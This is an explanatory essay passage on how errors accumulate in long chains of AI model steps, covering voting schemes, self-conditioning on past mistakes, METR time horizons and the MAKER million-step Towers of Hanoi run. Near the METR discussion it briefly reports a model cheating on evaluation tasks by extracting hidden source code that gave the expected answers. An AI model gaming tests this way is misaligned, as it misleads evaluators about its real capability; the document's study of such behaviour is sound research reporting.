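One commenter on Christiano's post objected that voting makes things worse on questions where most copies fail. Suppose agents never fail on 89 questions out of 90 but fail 90% of the time on the other one. Their average failure rate is 1%, which looks like the second row of the table. If three of them vote, the majority is wrong on the hard question 97.2% of the time, and the average failure rate rises to 1.08%. Another commenter added that three identical agents can't usefully be combined at all.

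The first commenter partly answered the objection by noting that Christiano treats failures on particular inputs as a separate problem, called security amplification. Christiano confirmed in the discussion that a good agent in his model must behave well on all inputs, so the theorem does not cover hard questions. That keeps the mathematics consistent, but a user who samples three answers from one predictor cannot exclude hard questions. The samples come from the same training and prompt, so they are likely to share blind spots. The commenter also wondered where failures would come from if good agents never failed on any input.

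In the discussion of *The Plan*, a post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, someone, apparently Wentworth himself, raised a different objection. It concerned an idealised hierarchy in which a person answers a question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same. The objector had worked in and around bureaucracies and thought this hierarchy would fail in the same ways. People at the top often can't convey exactly what they want, and those below have only the instructions to consult. If the first question gives them the wrong idea, there is "no error-correction mechanism for that". A person who can't tell an expert from a convincing fake in some field also can't delegate the choice of expert, because choosing the delegate raises the same difficulty.

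His opponent replied that a careful person would first give the question unaltered to several teams instead of dividing it immediately. Other teams would criticise the results, and everyone could trace their task back to the original request and ask about ambiguities. Such a hierarchy could spend more than 99% of its effort on avoiding errors. The objector answered that a question written in English is already an imperfect stand-in for what the person wants, and that software engineers regularly solve the wrong problem even after hearing the right one explained in full. He added that watching the hierarchy at work would not reveal an important question that nobody had thought to ask.

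The reply works only for ambiguities that someone notices. When nobody notices one, the errors are correlated, so three agents who all read "marriage distance" as the distance between the two churches will vote unanimously for the wrong table. If there is a 5% chance that the first instruction misleads everyone, the chain succeeds at most 95% of the time, however many agents vote on the later steps. The opponent conceded that the objection is stronger against systems that are practical to train, because they can't devote nearly all their effort to checking.

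### Relays and nested sums

Little of this was tested experimentally at first. Christiano funded a project to find out when repeated rounds of combining and imitation increase failures, and whether an explicit vote is necessary, but the researcher left the field in 2020 after some initial experiments. Other early trials tested only whether people or models can do long tasks in human-sized pieces.

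Ought, a research organisation, ran such trials with people. In its web application, Mosaic, participants answered questions by asking subquestions. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes a second project, Relay, which dropped that structure to see how people would divide a problem without it. Each Relay participant worked on a problem for ten minutes and left notes for the next. Some later participants spent their turns tidying the notes and setting out clear next steps, and ten minutes seems to have been too short to understand some of the problems.

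Participants in the relay spend part of each turn reading notes, which p^n doesn't account for. If reading takes seven of the ten minutes, only three remain for new work. If the notes keep growing, reading them eventually takes the whole turn, and even a participant who makes no mistakes adds nothing. But the trial provides little evidence about whether much larger schemes could work. From early on, Ought was considering bigger trees in which software would help divide the work or reuse earlier results.

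EleutherAI, a research group, tested the original GPT-3 without later training, which makes this one of the few experiments on something near a pure predictor. GPT-3 had to evaluate arithmetic expressions with nested brackets, such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. In one condition, the prompt contained ten worked examples showing every intermediate line, and GPT-3 wrote its own intermediate lines before the answer. In the other, the examples showed only problems and answers.

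| Levels of nesting | Correct, step by step | Correct, answered directly | Malformed working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 26% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 46% |

The steps helped a lot at every level. In a third condition, EleutherAI padded the direct prompts with blank tokens to allow as much computation as the stepwise version. The padded prompts did slightly worse than the plain direct ones, so the benefit came from the content of the intermediate lines.

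Accuracy fell faster than it would with a fixed error rate per level. If every level had the same 66% chance of success, accuracy would be 44% at two levels and 29% at three, but GPT-3 scored 39% and 17%. EleutherAI suggests that the individual steps became too complex. GPT-3 had to copy the whole remaining expression on each line, so deeper problems required longer lines with more brackets, and it often got the brackets wrong. Dividing a task may not make the steps easier if each step still has to include everything that remains of the task.

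The reported rates for mistakes within the working are unsuitable as per-step error rates. They are supposed to give the share of incorrect steps among well-formed answers, and they rise from 34% to 80%. But at three levels, about a third of the well-formed answers were correct, which is hard to reconcile with 80% of steps being wrong. The figures are also close to the overall share of wrong answers.

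In a second task, functions called other functions, so the work branched. GPT-3 first had to list the values it needed and later combine them. Accuracy was 22% at the first level, 5.7% at the second and 0.9% at the third, compared with 2.8%, 0.6% and zero for direct answers. The worked examples in the published prompts contain errors. One defines a function whose value at 5 is 44, gives the value as 5, and then calculates with 44. A predictor that continues such examples may make similar errors, so the prompt could partly explain the low scores.

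Worked examples made almost no difference on word problems from the MathQA dataset. GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22% on questions with five choices, where guessing would give 20%. These problems required working out which calculations to make, and the sample solutions often left out that reasoning. Dividing the task into steps had helped with the brackets because the person who wrote the prompt had already worked out the steps.

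### Two hundred summaries of one book

An OpenAI team that Christiano helped manage ran the largest of these early trials. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, though it could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of about 600 tokens each. The model summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of ten to thirteen, and repeated this until one summary of the book remained, usually after four levels. At each step it was also given as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

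A person could do each step in ten or fifteen minutes. Paid labelers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, and later compared pairs of the model's summaries. The researchers used those comparisons for reinforcement learning, so the model was not a pure predictor. Reading a whole book took a labeler more than twelve hours on average, and dividing the work made each piece of feedback over fifty times quicker to collect.

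Wu and colleagues ran the final test on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which had been in the training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, and more than 15% got a 5. Some human summaries scored no higher, but the model's were clearly worse on average and often read like lists of events.

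The summaries of whole books also scored well below the summaries from any single level of the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level. Labelers judged intermediate steps only against the summaries the model had received, so a step that accurately repeated an earlier error could still get the top score. The person rating the final summary had read the book and could see these errors. Some of the gap must also come from missing themes that no single step was wrong to leave out, such as a resentment that builds up through small details across many chapters. The trial doesn't separate these two causes or measure an error rate per step.

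An error can start with missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A competent person might have written the same from that passage alone.

Compression removes many errors. Two hundred summaries of up to 128 tokens contain at most 25,600 tokens, and the final summary has at most 384, so about one sentence in 67 would survive if sentences were chosen at random. But each level keeps whatever seems most important, so this error about a marriage proposal in a Jane Austen novel is far more likely to survive than a wrong eye colour. Unimportant details can also survive. An early version of the model, trained only to imitate the labelers, wrote a summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* that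 mentions a woman called Laura with breast cancer without saying who she is.

Errors also interfered with training. The model trained on summaries written by other versions of itself, so its own summaries were unfamiliar inputs, and Wu and colleagues expected this mismatch to be worst near the top of the tree. Inputs were also of lower quality at higher levels. Labelers agreed less with each other when the inputs were incoherent, so their feedback was less reliable where the task was hardest. Training on whole trees did no better than training on the first small part of each, and the last large model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers couldn't explain that drop and did not rule out a bug. More training on the lowest level generally improved the summaries one level up, as one would expect if many of the errors at higher levels came from lower ones.

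The researchers describe a possible fix in which labelers and models consult the original text whenever the summaries seem contradictory or confusing. They did not try it because GPT-3 could read too little at once and it would have complicated the labelers' work. It might not have caught the problem with the marriage proposal, since nothing in that summary looks contradictory. The researchers did not use voting either. They made three summaries of each book with each model by moving the boundaries between passages, and these summaries differed considerably. The differences would provide some of the variety that voting requires, but three different summaries of a novel also raise Christiano's problem of several good answers.

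Later models can process a whole novel in one prompt, so they don't need two hundred separate summaries, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that the man wants to dance. Chains are still necessary for work that is too long for one prompt or that takes many actions. Later work has also returned to von Neumann's redundancy, using it on a puzzle where every step has a single right answer. The method samples answers to each step until one leads by a set number of votes.

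## The running-sum experiment: how past mistakes raise the error rate

The voting calculations take each step's error rate as given. Sinha and colleagues measured how that rate changes as a chain goes on, using a simple task in which every step has one right answer that a program can check.

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. The running total starts at zero. Each turn, the model gets one of the words and must look up its number, add it to the total and reply with the new total, without showing any working. If the total is 20 and the next word is worth −35, the right reply is −15.

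Most long jobs also require a plan and some knowledge, so a model could fail because it chose the wrong steps or didn't know how to do them. This experiment provides the plan through the words and the knowledge through the dictionary, so the model only has to carry out the plan, which Sinha and colleagues call *execution*. They wanted to isolate execution because other researchers had taken failures on long puzzles as a sign that models can't reason.

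The experiment covered four Qwen3 models from Alibaba and three Gemma3 models from Google, with 100 runs each. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the gains from size did not shrink over the range tested.

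A model that fails half its runs within 15 turns must fail on about 4.5% of turns on average. Accuracy on the first turn is a poor guide to accuracy on later turns, partly because the total is still zero and there is nothing to add. Sinha and colleagues also tested the parts of the task separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding pairs of numbers. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep the total, they did much better than on the full task but still got slowly worse. Models seem to have trouble keeping a total while also looking things up. A minority of the errors were in formatting. Qwen3-8B, for example, often wrote out the whole sum where only the answer should go, and the researchers counted this as wrong because they had forbidden models to write out their working.

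### Replacing the record

Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on, and there are two obvious explanations. The conversation gets longer, and models handle long inputs less well. It also fills up with the model's own mistakes, which might make further mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*. Length and the number of mistakes grow together in an ordinary run, so observing more of these runs would not separate the two effects.

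The researchers therefore replaced the model's earlier replies with totals in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. Then they gave the model the next word and marked its reply. A reply counted as right if it correctly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make the next reply wrong. They tested different shares of errors at turn 100, which varied the number of mistakes while keeping the length of the record the same.

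When the record contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start because of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, and this additional loss is self-conditioning.

Increasing model size fixed only the drop in accuracy caused by length. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns had no errors. They still got worse as the researchers added errors to that record, and among the models compared, self-conditioning tended to increase with size.

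But self-conditioning can't explain why Qwen3-32B lost half its perfect runs so early. A run stays perfect only until its first mistake, and self-conditioning has no effect until there is a mistake in the record. The horizon length for flawless runs therefore depends only on accuracy after a clean record. Suppose a model errs on 1% of steps until its first mistake and on 10% afterwards. The chance that 100 steps contain no error is 37%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 1%. But the average number of errors rises from 1 to 4.3, and among runs with at least one error, it rises from 1.6 to nearly seven.

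### Why a predictor would do this

A record full of mistakes suggests that its author is careless. Suppose a predictor has to continue a clerk's ledger. Nine in ten clerks are careful and get 1% of entries wrong, while the rest are careless and get 30% wrong. After 20 correct entries, the clerk is almost certainly careful, and the chance that the next entry is wrong is 1.0%. That chance is still only 1.1% if one of the 20 entries is wrong, but it rises to 5.7% if two are wrong and 27% if three are.

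An accurate predictor of this ledger should make mistakes at those rates, even if it can do the sums perfectly. This would also explain why making the model larger doesn't fix the problem, since a better predictor is better at recognising a careless author. A predictor could infer a hidden AI from an improbable prompt in the same way, but here it infers an ordinary person who is bad at sums. Every step of a chain can therefore stay at human level while the predicted author becomes less competent.

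Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that the ability to learn a task from correct examples in a prompt could also make models learn from their own bad examples. The experiment doesn't show whether a model infers that the author is careless or copies a pattern. It is also indirect evidence about predictors, because developers had trained these models further to act as assistants.

Self-conditioning is different from inheriting a wrong value. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records and required each reply to begin with a count of the records so far. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then altered the model's history once, replacing the count with a number 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, adding one correctly each time but never repairing the mistake. In the two-state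 model of repair, r was effectively zero. The running sum was harder than this counting task because each turn required a lookup and a two-digit addition.

### Ways to reduce it

*Thinking* models reason at length in writing before they reply. Developers train them to do this with reinforcement learning, by rewarding correct final answers. When Sinha and colleagues turned on thinking in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

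Gemma3 models prompted to think step by step still got worse as errors accumulated, so writing out the working was not enough by itself. When the researchers removed the earlier working from the record, these models stopped producing any, apparently because the record now consisted of bare answers. The Qwen3 thinking models kept thinking even when their earlier working was removed. The researchers found that this new working did not refer back to earlier answers. All the earlier words were still in the conversation, so a model could add them up again without relying on its last total. The equivalent in the bicycle study would be to go back to the articles instead of trusting the merged paragraphs.

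Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may help by making a model pursue success at the task instead of the most likely continuation. If so, the training makes the chain more reliable by making the model less of a predictor, but the safety argument for asking only for human-level work applies only to predictors. A builder who relied on this training would therefore lose the main reason for building the chain that way. They also suggest that deleting old working helps because it leaves less for the model to imitate, which could help a pure predictor too. The thinking models had both the training and the deletion, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

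Deleting old turns also helped. With Gemma3-12B, the researchers kept only the most recent turns, and the fewer they kept, the longer the model remained accurate. This works because the last total contains everything the next turn needs from the earlier ones. It would fail in a task where step 90 depends on a detail from step 4. It also hides earlier mistakes without correcting them, so a wrong total stays wrong. A tree of tasks like the one in the bicycle study already has some of this protection, because its later tasks don't include the whole record.

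The researchers also prompted models to check the previous total at every turn and recalculate it if necessary. Gemma3 models with step-by-step working improved at first, but the checks used up the space in the prompt sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself. Such checking is a long task in its own right. A model that recalculated the whole sum at each of 100 turns would do 5,050 additions instead of 100. (Majority voting brought only a marginal gain.)

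A reliable reminder from outside works better. In Serval's ledger, when each message after the altered one began with the true count, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps. But the reminder came from a program that already had the right answer, and few chains have such a program.

Self-conditioning also seems to occur outside such artificial tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs on three tests of AI agents, looking for cases where earlier mistakes led to repeated ones. They found apparent cases in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which sets research questions, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They warn that whether a step in these tests is correct is often a matter of opinion. They also didn't replace the records of these runs, so the agents may have repeated mistakes only because they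 couldn't solve the problems.

### Many steps in one turn

A model can also receive a long list of words at once and reply only with the final total. Sinha and colleagues searched for the longest list that each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time. Without writing out intermediate steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 fell short of 80% on lists of more than six words. With thinking, models could add much longer lists, as the lengths below show. The last column gives the error rate per step that would produce each length if errors were independent and no model corrected itself.

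| Model | Steps in one turn, at 80% success | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These values are for 2025 models, which their developers have since replaced. Serval's 2026 test doesn't update them because it uses a different task and a small model without thinking. The lengths may also overstate how well a model handles steps that must be done in order, because in theory a model can add a list in parallel. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a chain of matrix multiplications, which is thought to be harder to do in parallel. Models that didn't write out their working couldn't multiply even two matrices, and thinking helped greatly here too.

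### A constant failure rate on real tasks

Real projects mix easy and difficult steps, and an agent can often undo a mistake. METR's horizon lengths offer some evidence on how failure rates change in such work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and METR timed paid professionals on most of them. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.

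Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a constant failure rate explains these results. For each minute that a human would need, the agent has the same chance of failing. Every agent then has a half-life h, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and for a task of t minutes

success = 2^(−t/h).

This is the p^n formula with minutes in place of steps. It makes a prediction that is easy to check. Setting success to 80% gives

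80% horizon = h × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32 × h,

so the 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon for every agent. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. But METR's estimate for 80% was 27 minutes, or 9% of the 50% horizon. The model was less reliable on short tasks than a constant rate predicts.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a formula with one more number, k:

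success = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as a task goes on if k is below 1. For every model, k was below 1, usually around 0.6. Ord found this consistency more convincing than the better fit, since an extra parameter always improves a fit. At 0.6, the failure rate falls by about 24% each time the elapsed time doubles. For the humans in METR's data, k was about 0.37, so their failure rate falls faster. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, a post based largely on its writer's experience at METR, also reports that the fitted failure rate falls.

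The following table shows what each value of k would mean for an agent with the same 50% horizon as Opus 4.5.

| k | 99% horizon | 80% horizon | Success on tasks four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant rate) | 4 minutes | 93 minutes | 6% |
| 0.6 (typical AI agent) | 15 seconds | 44 minutes | 20% |
| 0.37 (humans) | 0.2 seconds | 14 minutes | 31% |

The measured 27 minutes would require a k of about 0.48, between the values for typical agents and humans. For this reason, Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to the human value, but its estimated k was close to that of other agents. He was "pretty puzzled" and suspected noise.

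The horizon estimates are noisy. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5. The 80% horizon is also not a separate measurement, because METR fits a single curve with two adjustable numbers. This curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so if the 80% horizon is about 11 times shorter than the 50% horizon, the 20% horizon must be about 11 times longer, which here means 52 hours. Unexpected successes on very long tasks can therefore flatten the curve and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model has become no worse at short tasks. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.5 is by itself only weak evidence against a constant rate, and the finding that k was below 1 for every model is stronger evidence.

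### Easy tasks, hard tasks and steps within a run

Even a reliable finding that k is below 1 would not show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. METR compares different tasks of different lengths, and a model may be better at some tasks than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 33 minutes on 45% of tasks and 35 hours on the other 55%, with a constant failure rate within each group. Overall, it would succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and on 50% of tasks that last 4 hours 54 minutes, which almost exactly matches Opus 4.5.

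The average failure rate falls in this example because the hard tasks drop out. At the start, nearly half the runs are on hard tasks. After three hours, 98% of the runs that haven't failed are on easy ones, and the average rate is about a thirteenth of what it was. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that real tasks are mixed in a similar way. METR put the model's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks near that length, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

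Evidence from inside individual runs points the other way. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' accuracy per step on long tasks fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 44% in the last third. The first error tended to come about a third of the way through, and agents rarely recovered from it. A result in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also looks like self-conditioning. GPT-4's attempts to edit code through a program called SWE-agent eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit.

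Neither result establishes the cause. Failed edits are more common in difficult code, where the next edit is also more likely to fail. Later steps can also be harder than earlier ones. In Serval's ledger, the model had to recognise records it had seen before, and its error rate at this rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to about 1.1% in the second. The increase came from records it had last seen 150 or 300 steps before, which can only occur late, and from new records it mistook for old ones. It did not miss a larger share of the records last seen 5 or 40 steps before. To show self-conditioning, an experimenter has to change the mistakes in the model's history while keeping the task the same, as Sinha and colleagues did with the running sum.

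Longer tasks also hurt some models much more than others. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. At a constant failure rate, it would have completed 33.0% of the long ones, which were about four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents that persist in an error once they have made it. But a rising failure rate is not a general property of long tasks. The ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, where a constant rate predicts about 34%. They averaged 52.1% on the very long tasks, and the best three completed at least 79% of those.

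Newer models have made these curves harder to measure. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that the horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to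 design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

METR's long tasks also differ from a chain of human-level steps. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks. The twenty-four reading tasks in the bicycle study would likewise count as short tasks. Success in a chain like that depends on how reliably a model completes short tasks. For a given 50% horizon, a model is less reliable at short tasks if its failure rate falls with time than if the rate is constant. With the horizon of Opus 4.5 and a constant rate, an agent would complete 99% of four-minute tasks and would complete forty in a row 67% of the time. With a falling rate (k = 0.6), it would complete about 95% of them and would complete forty in a row only 11% of the time.

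Nobody has measured which is more accurate. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the one with k, but it gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long. The METR author estimates that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

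## One million steps of the Towers of Hanoi without an error

For a million-step chain to have a 95% chance of containing no errors, each step must fail less than once in about 20 million tries. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, completed a million steps without an error using gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that got roughly one answer in 1,000 wrong. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes their system, MAKER, which asks the model for each step several times and takes a vote.

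Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. Shojaee and colleagues had earlier asked leading models to write out the whole solution. The models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves), but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

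### One move

In MAKER, every move starts with a fresh call to the model. The prompt contains the rules, the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, which both go into the next prompt.

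Each prompt includes the current position and the last move, because the position alone doesn't show which part of the strategy applies. It leaves out all earlier moves, so prompts stay short even half a million moves in, and they contain no record of earlier mistakes that could cause self-conditioning. In tests on random steps, the error rate stayed about the same as the researchers added disks.

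MAKER starts with three replies per step. A small program discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or doesn't follow the required format. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match exactly. MAKER keeps requesting replies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other, then accepts that answer. The run took at least 3.1 million calls, and every move was right.

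### Why a small lead is enough

Let p be the probability that a vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all wrong votes go to the same rival answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a mirror sequence that ends with the rival k votes ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than the mirror and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely. The same ratio holds for every such pair, so these are also the odds that the vote picks the right answer. Written as a probability,

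chance that a step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 99%, a single vote has odds of 99 to 1. A lead of three raises them to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1. Over 1,048,575 steps that leaves 1.08 wrong moves on average and a 34% chance of none. A lead of four gives odds of 96 million to 1 and a 99% chance of a perfect run. (Christiano's three-way vote would leave about 312 wrong moves at the same accuracy.)

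Raising the required lead by one vote multiplies the odds of a correct step by 99, so a chain can be about 99 times as long with the same overall reliability. The required lead therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The table gives the smallest lead at which a chain finishes without error at least 95% of the time.

| Accuracy per vote | Lead for 1,000 steps | Lead for 1,048,575 steps | Lead for a billion steps | Average votes per step at 1,048,575 steps |
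|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4.1 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 75% | 9 | 16 | 22 | 32 |
| 60% | 25 | 42 | 59 | 210 |

The average number of votes is about k/(2p − 1), which grows without limit as p approaches one half. If p is below one half and there is only one rival answer, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

This gave the researchers a way to choose a model before paying for the full run. They estimated each model's accuracy on a sample of steps and calculated the cost of a 95% chance of success. Of the OpenAI models sold only as a service, o3-mini made the fewest errors and gpt-4.1-nano was cheapest per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had the lowest total cost. A reasoning model would have cost more even if it never made a mistake and needed only one call per step. *EMS* (2026) describes a later method that aims to match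 a full majority vote among different models with fewer calls, by consulting the models one at a time in order of a score and stopping early.

### Why each call makes only one move

Suppose a call made m moves instead of one. Two replies would match only if all m moves matched. A reply is entirely right with probability p^m, and its likeliest rival, which contains one particular slip, has probability (1 − p) × p^(m−1). The ratio between the two is the same as before, so a lead of k is just as decisive. But together the two answers make up only

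p^m + (1 − p) × p^(m−1) = p^(m−1)

of all replies. The rest contain other combinations of errors and rarely match each other, so they cost money without helping to decide the vote.

The cost per move of a useful vote therefore rises exponentially with m, by a factor of 1/p^(m−1). At 99% accuracy, it is 2.7 times as high with 100 moves per call as with one, and about 23,000 times as high with 1,000. The real increase would probably be steeper, since p is likely to fall as a reply gets longer. Programs that take a vote among complete solutions, as many coding systems do, have the same problem when solutions are long.

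### Errors that several votes share

All these figures assume that errors are independent. Before the full run, the researchers had gpt-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 random steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. This supports the assumption, but only weakly. Suppose one step in 100 is hard and goes wrong 10% of the time, while the others never go wrong. The average error rate is still 1 in 1,000, and there is a 37% chance that two runs over 10,000 steps would share no errors. But with a lead of three, the full puzzle would contain about 14 wrong moves.

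The full run provides better evidence. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been at most one or two such steps. There were many more when the researchers allowed long replies and used a program to repair malformed ones, for example by adding a missing bracket. Discarding long and malformed replies removed some of the shared errors.

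Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time. They were so rare that excluding them barely changed the average error rate, but they were concentrated where several votes failed together. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a long or malformed reply is a sign that the model's reasoning went wrong earlier. At step 539,011, one reply incorrectly described a disk underneath the smallest one as free to move. It then listed three legal moves where the strategy allows for only one, and kept returning to the contradiction until it reached the limit of 2,048 tokens. Discarding such replies adds few calls if they are rare. For example, discarding one reply in twenty raises the number of calls by about 5%.

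Step 10,241 was the hardest and took 18 votes. Since the winning answer needed a lead of three, at least eight of those votes must have been wrong. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this would practically never happen in a million steps, so the error rate on this step must have been close to one half. In the two wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model had read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and taken the bottom disk for the top one. Both answers contain the same wrong move but give different resulting positions, so they counted as separate candidates, whereas a vote on the move alone would have combined them.

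Both positions were also illegal, with a larger disk on a smaller one. The published format check only requires each of the twenty disks to appear exactly once. Another line of code enforcing the puzzle's rule would have rejected both. Meyerson and colleagues found no reason why this step was so much harder than the steps around it. They suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, so that a peculiarity of one wording can't affect every vote.

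More votes would not have helped if a wrong answer had been the most likely one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that as one model is sampled more times, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common. The right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong ones are scattered. But in a chain where every step must be right, a single step on which a wrong answer is more common would ruin the result.

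Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate a similar limit for a simple case in which all the answers to a step sometimes fail together. If ε is each answer's error rate and ρ is the correlation between answers, voting can't reduce the error rate below ρ × ε. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a correlation of 1% would leave about ten wrong moves in the 20-disk puzzle. MAKER's perfect run suggests such failures were much rarer in that run. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites the run as support for its theory of redundancy, but that theory covers agents that give no answer. Anchan and Sen point out that it leaves out confident wrong answers and correlated failures.

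Shared failures are far more common on harder problems. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 250 pairs of mathematics problems and counted an attempt as successful only if both answers were right. GPT-OSS-120B succeeded on 19.6% of pairs with one attempt, 36.8% with eight and 38.4% with 128. If every pair had been equally hard and the attempts independent, eight attempts would have solved 83%. The sampling settings varied, and some attempts may have failed because of a length limit. Even so, about six pairs in ten remained unsolved after 128 attempts, and a vote can't select an answer that no attempt produced.

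### Why voting barely helped with running sums

In the running-sum experiment, Sinha and colleagues also tried majority voting. On each turn they took several answers without working from Gemma3-12B, enough to use as many tokens as one answer with step-by-step working. Voting helped only marginally, and much less than the working did. If errors were independent, a vote of three would lengthen the 50% horizon of a model that is wrong on 5% of turns from 14 turns to about 95. The small gain suggests that many of the errors were shared across the answers.

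One likely reason is that the running-sum voters couldn't write out any working. In MAKER, the model usually works through the position before it states a move, and even a reply that Meyerson and colleagues gave as a short example is 256 tokens long. Part of the voting test also used two words per turn, which none of the Qwen3 or Gemma3 models could handle without writing out their working, so there were few right answers to vote for.

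The running-sum voters also all received the same conversation, including its earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning would have raised all their error rates at once. MAKER's voters received only the accepted position, and MAKER discarded suspicious replies before counting votes.

The two experiments used different tasks and models, so they don't show how much each difference matters. The sums would be easy to run in MAKER's way, with a fresh call for each step, since each call needs only the dictionary, the last total and the next word. Sinha and colleagues found that shorter histories keep a model accurate for longer, which suggests that this would help, but neither team tried it.

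### Tasks without a known strategy

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the million-step run. The puzzle suits the method unusually well, because the researchers knew how to divide it and could put a correct strategy in every prompt. A short ordinary program can also solve it. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they were testing whether a language model can carry out a very long procedure without errors, not trying to find a solution. They distinguish this from *insight*, their term for coming up with the plan, which they leave largely to future work.

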